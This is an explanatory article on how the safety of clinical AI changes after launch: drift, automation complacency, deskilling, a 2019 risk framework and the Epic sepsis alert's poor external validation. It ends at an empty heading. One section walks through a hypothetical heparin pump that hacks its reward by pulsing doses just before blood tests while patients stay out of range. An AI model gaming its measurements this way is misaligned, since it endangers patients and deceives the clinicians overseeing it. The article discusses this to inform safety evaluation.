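# Safety risks of clinical AI over time: performance drift, automation complacency and skill erosion

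## What clinical AI tools do and how their safety can change after launch

Clinical AI is software that predicts, detects or advises in patient care. Developers build it with machine learning, which means they fit a program to many past examples instead of writing its rules by hand. It includes models that estimate a patient's risk of a disease, programs that mark suspicious areas on a scan, and large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and produce text in reply to a question. Regulators and hospitals tend to judge such software around the time of its introduction, but its safety depends on conditions that shift afterwards. Patients and equipment change, clinicians get used to the software and check it less, and a doctor who relies on it for years may lose the ability to notice its errors. A 2019 framework sorts these risks into short-, medium- and long-term ones.

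### Four kinds of tool

A risk score turns routine data in the patient record into a probability. For example, software in a hospital's electronic record might use an inpatient's pulse, temperature and blood results to make an hourly estimate of the chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If the estimate passes a threshold the hospital has set, an alert appears on a nurse's screen. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals had predictive models in their electronic records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Roughly nine in ten of those hospitals used them to predict inpatients' risks or likely course. The 71% counts older statistical models as well as machine learning, and billing and scheduling software as well as clinical scores, so it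 is only a loose measure of clinical AI use. Hospitals that belong to a larger system were much more likely to have such models than independent ones (86% compared with 37%).

Computer-aided detection (CADe) tools mark suspected lesions on images and video for a doctor to look at. During a colonoscopy, the software outlines possible polyps on the monitor while the doctor moves the camera, and the doctor decides whether to remove them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI support affects doctors' diagnoses, cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, in 54.8% of patients with CADe and 40.4% without it. In the United Kingdom, 75% of radiology departments used some form of AI in 2025, and 58% used it to pick out features on scans, according to a census that every department answered (Royal College of Radiologists,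 *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*).

Chatbots give written answers to physicians' typed questions. The best-documented one is OpenEvidence, an American platform that summarises medical journals and guidelines and links to them. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors* describes two cases reported by NBC News. One physician used the platform to find out whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug, and another to confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan rather than an X-ray. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that the platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and that 51.9% of queries concerned clinical decisions. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence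 is all the rage. But who is using it?* notes that three of the study's co-authors work for the company, which also supplied the data. This matters little for a count of users. A larger limitation is that query logs do not record whether a doctor followed the answer or whether the patient did better for it.

Note-drafting software, often sold as an "ambient scribe", records the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note for the clinician to review. It is a borderline case of clinical AI because a note need not contain a prediction or advice, but it poses a similar safety problem. If the draft leaves out an allergy and the clinician signs it, the next doctor relies on a faulty note. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) reported that 62.6% of US hospitals using records from Epic, the country's largest vendor, had adopted such tools in June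 2025. The study counted a hospital as an adopter if its parent health system had installed a tool or was still installing one, so the share of hospitals where clinicians used it was probably lower.

Surveys of individual clinicians give a rough check on these institutional counts. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians said they used at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. (The survey's headline figure of 81% includes those who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The most common use was summarizing research, at 39%, while 28% used AI for visit notes and other records and 17% for help with diagnosis. The publisher Elsevier surveyed 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries, including the United States, and found that 49% used an AI tool for work, according to Business Standard's *Clinicians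 embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance*.

### How to measure whether a tool is accurate

Most of the measures come from one simple table. Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis alert on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom a test or reader flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the test or reader does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Sánchez cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a program that screened for eye disease without a specialist reached a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

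Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. In the table it is 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alerts are false even though the specificity is 90%. It depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same software ran on 1,000 patients of whom only 10 had sepsis, it would produce 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, and the positive predictive value would drop to about 7%. An alert can therefore become much less informative when a hospital starts to admit healthier patients, even if the software does not change.

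Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with a condition above those without it, across all thresholds. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and 0.8 means that the model puts 80 of 100 such pairs in the right order.

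Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model assigns 100 patients a 20% risk of a condition, about 20 of them should turn out to have it. If only 10 do, the model overstates their risk by a factor of two. A model can discriminate well and still be miscalibrated, because doubling every patient's predicted risk doesn't change their ranking or the AUC. But it can change who gets treated. If a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 15%, patients whose real risk is 10% will be treated because the model puts them at 20%. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide for researchers, recommends assessing both calibration and discrimination, because poor calibration leads to systematic over- or undertreatment, yet studies report calibration less often than discrimination.

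### The clinician, the tool and the workflow

All of these numbers can describe the software on its own, but the patient's safety depends on what happens after the output appears. In the earlier example, no alert appeared for 10 patients with sepsis. If doctors examine every patient as they did before the hospital bought the software, they might recognise sepsis in 7 of the 10, leaving 3 untreated. If they have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, they might recognise it in only 2, leaving 8 untreated. The software's sensitivity is 80% in both cases. Safety also depends on workflow, meaning the order of the steps, who receives the output and how much time that person has. An alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics adds nothing, however accurate it is. Sánchez therefore argues that evaluators should study the clinician and the system working together, and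 that a model's score on a curated test set is no substitute.

Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registries and the medical literature for every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by December 2025, and found only three that had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. The FDA also evaluates a device at one point in time and presumes that it will stay largely the same in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Even software that does stay the same can become less safe, because it may fit the incoming data less well, clinicians may check its output less carefully, and their own skills may decline.

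Distributional shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. It can exist from the first day, when a hospital installs a model built elsewhere, or develop later, when the laboratory buys a new analyser or a new treatment alters the usual course of a disease. Performance drift is a change in a deployed model's accuracy or calibration over time. Shift often causes drift, but a change in data that have little bearing on the prediction may leave accuracy intact. Drift is easy to miss at the bedside because the software still returns the same output for the same input. Sánchez calls this "silent drift". To detect it, someone has to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients. Chang and colleagues found that 79% of US hospitals with predictive models did some evaluation or monitoring after launch, but only 58% did so for all or most of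 their models.

Automation bias and automation complacency can both lead clinicians to miss an AI tool's errors. Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself. For example, a doctor may drop a correct diagnosis because a chatbot suggested another, or a radiologist may pass over a tumour because the software didn't mark it. Automation complacency is checking a system less closely because it is usually right. The two often occur together, and writers don't always distinguish them. Automation bias is a fault in weighing evidence and can occur on the first day with a new tool, even when the clinician looks carefully. Complacency is a fault of attention that grows as clinicians have good experience with the tool. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician who reviews AI output as the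 "final filter" and warns that clinicians are liable to miss rare errors, an effect that attention researchers had studied in other automated systems long before. Improving the software can therefore make each remaining error harder to catch.

Unassisted performance is how well a clinician does a task with the AI switched off. It distinguishes a lapse of attention from a loss of skill, because a complacent radiologist who concentrates can still read as well as ever. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a clinician already had, through reliance on a system. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because a system did the task from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing these terms together, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning a faulty way of reasoning from wrong AI output. Deskilling is easier to detect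 than never-skilling, at least in principle, because a hospital can compare a clinician's present results with earlier ones, whereas a trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare.

In the American Medical Association's survey, 88% of doctors were at least mildly concerned about skill loss, and those early in their careers worried more. The survey records only opinions, and the 88% includes doctors who were just mildly concerned. The doctors with the most still to learn are also heavy users of OpenEvidence. TechTarget reports that active users with under 10 years in practice make 43.4 queries a month, compared with 29.9 for those with 20 years or more.

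### How the changes can combine

A hypothetical case shows why considering these changes one at a time is risky. A hospital installs software that marks suspected lung cancers on chest scans. In the first year, the software marks 90 of every 100 scans that contain a cancer. The radiologist still reads every scan in full and finds the cancer in 8 of the other 10, so the hospital misses 2.

In the third year the hospital replaces its scanner. The new images have a slightly different texture, and the software now marks only 75 cancers in 100. If the radiologist still had her old habits and skill, she would find 20 of the remaining 25, and the misses would rise from 2 to 5. But after two years of reliable marks, she only glances over unmarked scans. She finds 5 of the 25, and the hospital misses 20.

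Suppose the hospital now suspects a problem and asks her to reread the unmarked scans with full attention. She has done little searching for two years, and she finds 12 of the 25 cancers where she would once have found 20. The hospital adds her 12 to the software's 75, takes 87 as the total number of cancers, and calculates a sensitivity of 75 out of 87, or 86%. The same calculation in the first year would have given 90 out of 98, or 92%. The software's true sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 75%, but the audit shows a drop of only about 6 percentage points because the hospital measured the software against a reader whose skill had also declined.

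## The 2019 framework of short-, medium- and long-term risks

*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) sets out the framework for hospital safety staff who had to judge a fast-growing body of research on machine learning. It lists eleven risks, with a clinical example of each. The three terms follow the order in which Challen and colleagues expected the technology to arrive: first software that classifies patients, then software that recommends treatments, and finally software that treats patients on its own and keeps learning. "Short-term" therefore refers to the first of these stages, not to the period soon after a hospital switches the software on.

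### Short-term risks

The framework's example of distributional shift is a model that predicted acute kidney injury and became less accurate as disease patterns changed. Differences in equipment can also cause shift. A program that read eye scans worked on images from one machine but not from another until its developers added a step that made the images comparable. Developers sometimes create shift on purpose by training a model on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, because algorithms learn better that way. If the disease is rare, the model then over-diagnoses it unless they correct for the difference. Shift doesn't always do harm, though. A sepsis model from intensive care also did well in a community hospital.

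Insensitivity to impact means that software treats all errors as equally bad. Dermatologists who can't tell whether a mole is malignant tend to call it malignant, because a needless biopsy is a small harm and a missed melanoma can kill. Software trained only for accuracy doesn't err on the side of caution in this way. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 lesions are malignant. A cautious dermatologist catches 48 of them and wrongly flags 150 harmless ones, so she is right 848 times. The software catches 40 and wrongly flags 40, so it is right 950 times. Its accuracy is ten percentage points higher, but it misses ten cancers and she misses two. If a missed cancer is as bad as 50 needless biopsies, her errors do as much harm as 250 needless biopsies and the software's do as much as 540. *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence* (Challen, 2019), a follow-up article published six months later,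 describes a real comparison of this kind, in which software beat clinicians overall on test cases of skin disease but missed more of the malignant ones.

A black-box system gives a prediction without reasons that a person can inspect. For example, a flaw in the training data of a chest X-ray program might be discovered only after prolonged use. For images, developers can produce a "saliency map", which highlights the areas that most influenced the prediction. A risk score that combines blood results and past diagnoses has no image to highlight, so testers have to vary the inputs and see how the output changes.

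In an unsafe failure mode, the software makes a prediction that it should have withheld. For instance, it may report a low risk of disease when important data are missing, and the clinician sees a score that looks like any other. Challen and colleagues recommend that software withhold a prediction when its confidence is low. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, similarly recommends that a model flag a rare tumour type as uncertain to trigger an expert review. This is difficult because a model can be highly confident in a wrong prediction when a patient differs from those in its training data.

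### Medium-term risks

In the example of automation complacency, a busy clinician stops considering alternatives once a usually reliable system agrees with the diagnosis. The authors define complacency broadly enough to include automation bias. They note that people are least likely to catch an error when they are handling several tasks near the end of a shift and the system has been reliable. They also expect complacency to worsen the effects of distributional shift, since a busy doctor is unlikely to question a usually reliable program when it confidently misreads an unfamiliar image.

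Reinforcement of outmoded practice occurs when a model learns from past treatment and keeps recommending it after medicine has changed. Suppose a regulator withdraws an unsafe drug. In a rule-based system, a pharmacist can delete the rule that recommends the drug and write one for its replacement. A machine-learning model has no such rule, because it learned to recommend the drug from thousands of old records in which doctors prescribed it. Few records yet exist of patients on the replacement. The hospital can add a filter that blocks the old drug, but the model still won't be able to predict which patients need the new one, or at what dose. For that, the developer needs new data, which experts may have to label by hand.

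Regulation can lengthen the delay. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China requires companies to lock a medical algorithm while it is in use, and a retrained version needs a new review if its performance has changed significantly. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* describes a similar rule in the European Union, where any significant change to an algorithm requires a new assessment. The FDA lets companies seek advance approval for specified updates, but RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices* reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan for such updates. The review that delays a correction also stops a company from releasing a harmful update overnight, but these rules make outmoded practice a more serious risk than if companies could retrain at will. A chatbot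 that looks up current guidelines is probably less exposed, because its operator can replace an outdated document without retraining the model.

A self-fulfilling prediction helps cause the outcome it predicts. In the framework's example, a model gives certain cancer patients a poor prognosis, so doctors offer them palliative instead of curative care. Their deaths then reinforce the model.

### Long-term risks

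The long-term list comes from AI research outside medicine. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It describes five problems and sorts them by where the design goes wrong. Negative side effects and reward hacking come from a badly chosen objective, the quantity that the software maximises. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because this gets the job done faster (a side effect), or disable its vision because it earns a reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking). Scalable oversight is a problem when the designers can recognise a good result but can't practically check often. Safe exploration and distributional shift concern the learning process, and can cause harm even if the objective is right.

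Challen and colleagues moved distributional shift, which can affect any trained model, to the short term. They kept the other four for the long term and gave each a medical form:

- **Negative side effects:** an automatic ventilator keeps a patient's oxygen level up now, at the cost of lasting lung damage.
- **Reward hacking:** a heparin pump produces good results at the moment of the blood test and poor control the rest of the time.
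- **Unsafe exploration:** the same pump tries dangerously large doses to find out whether they work faster.
- **Unscalable oversight:** an insulin pump can adjust the dose only if the patient records everything they eat.

All four examples involve software that controls treatment directly. Amodei and colleagues thought that a system has relatively little potential for harm if it only makes recommendations, but that people may be unable to correct it in time if it has direct control. In 2019, Challen and colleagues called these risks "merely theoretical" in medicine.

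### How a heparin pump could hack its reward

The drug heparin prevents blood clots. Too much causes bleeding and too little lets clots form, so hospitals monitor its effect with a blood test of clotting time, the activated partial thromboplastin time (aPTT). A typical target is 60 to 100 seconds, which is easy to miss. *Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* cites a study in which up to two-thirds of patients at one institution received a non-optimal first dose.

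Nemati and colleagues tried to improve on this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions bring the most reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support* (2019) reports that they used the records of 4,470 intensive-care patients. The reward was 1 when a patient's aPTT was in the target range, and fell quickly towards −1 as the aPTT moved away from that range.

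Doctors want the patient to be in range for as much of the day as possible:

*goal = hours in range ÷ total hours*

But nobody measures the aPTT continuously. The program receives a reward only for the test results:

*reward = r(test 1) + r(test 2) + r(test 3) + …*

Challen and colleagues imagined a pump that exploits this gap. With invented numbers, and a test every six hours, it could happen as follows.

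1. The pump gives too little heparin, and the patient's aPTT is about 45 seconds.
2. While trying out different doses, the pump happens to give a large pulse just before a nurse draws blood. Heparin acts fast, so the aPTT rises to 80 seconds.
3. The test shows 80 seconds and the program receives the full reward of 1. The patient is back below 60 seconds soon afterwards, but there is no test to show it.
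4. The learning algorithm makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely. After many repetitions, the pump gives a pulse before every test.

Over a day, the pulses can earn more than good treatment does:

| | Steady infusion | Pulse before each test |
|---|---|---|
| Test results (seconds) | 75, 80, 104, 85 | 80, 80, 80, 80 |
| Reward | 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 1 = 3.8 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Hours in range | 21 of 24 | 4 of 24 |

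This doesn't require any intent to deceive. Amodei and colleagues call the problem a partially observed goal and connect such failures with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. When doctors set the dose, four tests a day give a fair picture of the other hours, because doctors don't time the heparin to suit the test. Once the pump learns to do so, the tests no longer give that picture. Testing at random times would help, as would a second reward for keeping the dose steady.

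The heparin example remains a thought experiment. The program that Nemati and colleagues built could not have added a pulse between tests, because it chose a dose to last until the next test. It also learned from old records without treating anyone. Later projects such as *Development and Validation of Heparin Dosing Policies* (2024) also learned from recorded data. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics*, a 2026 review, says that reinforcement learning for dosing still needs prospective validation, among other things, before hospitals can use it.

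### The questions for safety staff

Challen and colleagues turned the short- and medium-term risks into a list of questions, most of them about distributional shift. They ask whether anyone has tested the system in different places, on different record software and in different populations. They also ask whether the labels in the training data record a concrete outcome or only a clinician's opinion, whether the hospital is using the system for the diagnostic purpose it was trained for, and how the system will be monitored and adjusted for drift.

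Other questions are whether the system errs on the side of caution when a mistake would be serious, whether it recognises unfamiliar input, whether clinicians can interpret its predictions, and how it conveys its certainty. The last two are how the system can cope with an abrupt change in clinical practice and which existing practices it reinforces. None of the questions covers the four long-term risks. The authors also wanted hospitals to hold diagnostic software to the same standard as a new laboratory screening test, and to compare it with existing scores, ideally in a randomised trial.

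These are good questions to ask a vendor, and a hospital could use them today with few changes. Their weakness is that nearly all of them concern the software. Automation complacency, for example, is covered only by a design question about whether the system shows how certain it is. None of them covers how often clinicians overrule the system, whether they do so less often than they did a year ago, or how well they perform without it. A vendor can't answer these questions before the sale because the answers depend on what the hospital's staff do afterwards.

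### Technology maturity and time since launch

The framework's terms are a poor guide to when a hospital will meet each risk. It places automation complacency in the medium term, but the paper also says that complacency can occur with any type of decision support, and cites a 2003 study in which a computer's wrong readings of electrocardiograms misled doctors. The framework classes drift as a short-term risk, under distributional shift, because even the simplest model can suffer from it, but drift can take years to appear.

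Their table omits deskilling, and they mention responsibility only when remarking that clinicians may transfer it to the machine. One likely reason is that Amodei and colleagues had sorted accidents by faults in the technical design, and a radiologist getting out of practice isn't such a fault. Challen discussed both subjects in the follow-up article. He found limited evidence of deskilling but thought never-skilling more apparent. He compared this with the stethoscope, which matters less now that doctors have ultrasound of the heart. He noted that the comparison is limited because clinicians are supposed to catch a learning system's mistakes.

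Sorting the same risks by time since launch gives a different order. The times are rough estimates of the earliest a hospital could expect to see each problem.

| Time since launch | Risk | Term in the 2019 table |
|---|---|---|
| First day | Mismatch between the developer's data and the hospital's; insensitivity to impact; black-box decisions; unsafe failure mode | Short |
| First days, if the software controls treatment and keeps learning | Negative side effects; reward hacking; unsafe exploration | Long |
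| First serious error | Unclear responsibility | None |
| Weeks to months | Automation complacency | Medium |
| Weeks to months, as patient numbers grow | Unscalable oversight | Long |
| Months to years | Performance drift | Short |
| Months to years | Outmoded practice; self-fulfilling predictions | Medium |
| Months to years | Deskilling; never-skilling | None |

Distributional shift now appears twice, as an initial mismatch and as later drift. A hospital can find the mismatch by testing the software on data from its own past patients before launch, but to find drift, it has to keep repeating the test for as long as it uses the software. Unsafe exploration moves from the end of the list to near the beginning, and a safety officer who took "long-term" to mean "later" would look for it too late, because a pump that learns by trial and error has the least data to learn from on its first day.

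Time since launch isn't a perfect guide either. A major update can restart the count for the software, and the count starts separately for each new nurse or trainee. Ordering risks by the maturity of the technology remains more useful for a regulator who wants to know what kinds of product to prepare for.

### How the predictions have aged

Challen and colleagues correctly predicted that short-term use would concentrate on diagnostic support. The Congressional Research Service reports that most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices the FDA had authorised by mid-2026 were for radiology, cardiology and neurology. They were also right that continuous learning would be slow to reach patients, partly because rules require companies to lock their algorithms. But their sequence includes nothing like a general medical chatbot such as OpenEvidence.

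The forecast about autonomy did worse. Challen and colleagues wrote that autonomous systems were a "long way off" in medicine, but the FDA had authorised one in April 2018, before they submitted their paper on 23 May. This was IDx-DR, the eye-screening program from the 900-patient trial that Sánchez cites. It decides without a doctor whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. Its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Challen and colleagues were writing about systems that act alone and also keep learning, though, and IDx-DR doesn't learn from the patients it screens. They wrongly expected the two abilities to arrive together. Autonomy came first, and it makes the short-term risks more dangerous because no clinician is there to notice when a locked program misreads an unfamiliar image.

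Autonomous AI has since spread from screening to treatment. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any prescription is sent and the next 1,000 afterwards, and then the software works alone. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. Without review, those renewals would have gone straight to the pharmacy, though the 9% doesn't measure harm. The pilot is still small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data showing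 that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September.

In October 2026 Utah went further and let a company called Nolla Health use AI to write first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes the plan for oversight. A doctor reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance and the next 400 patients' each week, and after that spot-checks at least 10% once a month. This is a form of unscalable oversight that Challen and colleagues didn't foresee. They imagined software that needs more monitoring than anyone can provide, whereas Utah's plan reduces monitoring as the number of patients grows. If the software wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and five contained a serious error, a doctor who checked a random 100 would have about a 59% chance of seeing none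 of the five. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and dryness, but it would be a weak safeguard for heparin.

Two ideas from Challen's follow-up article have held up better. He argued that a very capable system should face something like the qualifications and performance reviews of a human clinician. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that in 2026 the FDA said it was considering a similar approach for generative AI. Challen also thought that such a system would need insurance against its own errors, and that it would take a "brave company" to offer it first. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that Doctronic had malpractice cover for its AI by January 2026.

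## Harm from the first day: the Epic sepsis alert

Clinical AI can perform badly from the day a hospital switches it on. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that Epic Systems built into its electronic patient records to warn clinicians of sepsis early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a test of it. In 2021, researchers at one of those hospitals found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and that about seven in eight of its alerts were false.

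### How the model reached hundreds of hospitals

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a regression model, a formula that gives each item in the patient's record a fixed weight and combines the weighted items into a score between 0 and 100. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

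Hospitals had good reasons to switch on Epic's sepsis model. It was free, and it was easy to add because more than half of US hospitals and health systems already used Epic's records. *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, which found that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its predictive algorithms. Epic replied that the programme was voluntary and that hospitals could qualify with another company's sepsis model.

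Epic's information sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that nobody had published an independent check of that figure. Karandeep Singh chaired the machine learning committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, which used the model. He became curious about how little vendors disclosed about their tools and helped lead the first large test.

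### What the alert did per 1,000 admissions

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Sánchez gives the main results as an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. For every 1,000 admissions, that means:

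| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was correct only 63% of the time, but that figure is the AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients. The alert was right for 797 of the 1,000 patients in the table, or about 80%. That percentage means very little, because software that never raised an alert would have been right for 934.

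Clinicians recognise a lot of sepsis without software, so an alert matters most for patients they would otherwise treat late. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time, meaning no later than three hours after sepsis began. The model flagged 183 patients whose antibiotics were late or never came, which is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, or one for every 38 patients with an alert. It missed roughly 680 others who were also treated late, so it flagged about one in five of the patients who most needed a warning.

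In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons why these results were so much worse than Epic's own. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, and could not learn from the cases they overlooked. Singh thought Epic had used the wrong definition of sepsis for patients, but he did not think it had made an error in its analysis.

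### Why nobody at the bedside noticed

A doctor who looks after 100 of these patients sees about 18 with alerts, of whom 2 have sepsis. Another 4 patients have sepsis but no alert. She treats most of them in time on her own judgement, and the screen doesn't show that the software missed them. She does notice alerts that seem false, but if a flagged patient gets antibiotics and stays well, the alert may have been false or it may have prevented sepsis.

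To measure sensitivity, someone has to find every patient who had sepsis, including those without an alert, and look up their earlier scores. Ordinary incident reports are a poor substitute because nurses are unlikely to report an alert that never appeared. AHRQ warns that existing safety systems may need adjustment to capture AI errors, and advises hospitals to compare a tool's real performance with the vendor's figures.

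### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many that are false or add nothing new. It is almost the reverse of automation complacency.

At Michigan Medicine, Singh calculated that clinicians would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. Healthcare Innovation gives a figure of 15 for a similar policy. If clinicians re-evaluated patients at every alert, they would need to evaluate 109 to find one who would develop sepsis within four hours, which would take about 18 hours at ten minutes each.

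Few wards can spare 18 hours, so staff start to skip alerts. They can't tell in advance which ones are correct, so if they respond to only half, they act on about 11 of the 66 cases of sepsis per 1,000 admissions instead of 22. The sensitivity of the whole process then drops from 33% to 17%, although the software hasn't changed. A sudden increase in alerts, such as the one early in the COVID-19 pandemic, makes this worse. Singh says in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only a limited number.

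The accuracy studies don't establish how many patients were harmed. The likely harms are unnecessary antibiotics, time taken from sicker patients and false reassurance when no alert appears. There is stronger evidence that the original model often failed to help than that it injured people.

### Alerts that arrive after treatment has begun

A sepsis score can look accurate and still be useless if it depends on what clinicians have already done. Suppose a patient develops a fever at 8:00. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. The score includes the antibiotic order, and an alert appears at 9:20. At 10:00 blood results show organ damage, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with a warning 40 minutes early. But the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert, so it gave her no new information.

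*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from predictions like this, using data from 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine from 2018 to 2020. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for suspected sepsis) before the patient met the criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

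| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model goes from very good to no better than chance. Kamran and colleagues think one cause is that the model uses antibiotics as an input. Another is that less data is available early in a hospital stay, which would worsen any model's predictions. To separate the two, they built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, only items such as vital signs, nursing scores and past visits. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but by less than Epic's. So the reliance on clinicians' actions probably explains part of the fall, but not all of it. The simple model's 0.51 also suggests that predicting sepsis before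 a doctor suspects it is very hard.

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a similar delay in two public emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert was live during the study, so it may have prompted some of the orders the researchers used to identify sepsis, which would tend to make the model look better than it was.

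### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 results. A spokesperson told TechTarget that clinicians recognise many septic patients anyway, and that the model is meant to find the harder cases, up to four hours earlier. On this view, the important number is the 183 patients the model caught who might otherwise have been missed. Epic is right to judge the model by such patients, but the model missed nearly four times as many of them as it caught.

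Epic also argued that Michigan Medicine had set a low threshold, which tends to produce more false alarms. The threshold was 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but also lowered sensitivity below 33%.

Epic's best argument was its report to Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis mortality had fallen by 22% at Prisma Health, a health system in South Carolina, and that deaths from sepsis had fallen by 7% at Yale. In the same article, some hospitals reported benefits to patients after refining the model, which took at least a year. A published before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues (2023) also found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after an alert based on the model was introduced.

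Studies of this kind can show a fall in mortality even when an alert saves nobody. Suppose that 20 of 100 patients with sepsis die in the year before a hospital introduces an alert. The next year, 20 of 100 similar patients die, but staff also look harder for sepsis and record 50 additional mild cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality falls from 20% to about 15% (22 of 150). Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, raise this problem with Cull's study, along with its use of billing codes to identify sepsis. The alert may still have reduced deaths, but the study can't separate the alert's effect from that of the hospital's other efforts to improve sepsis care.

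### The revised model

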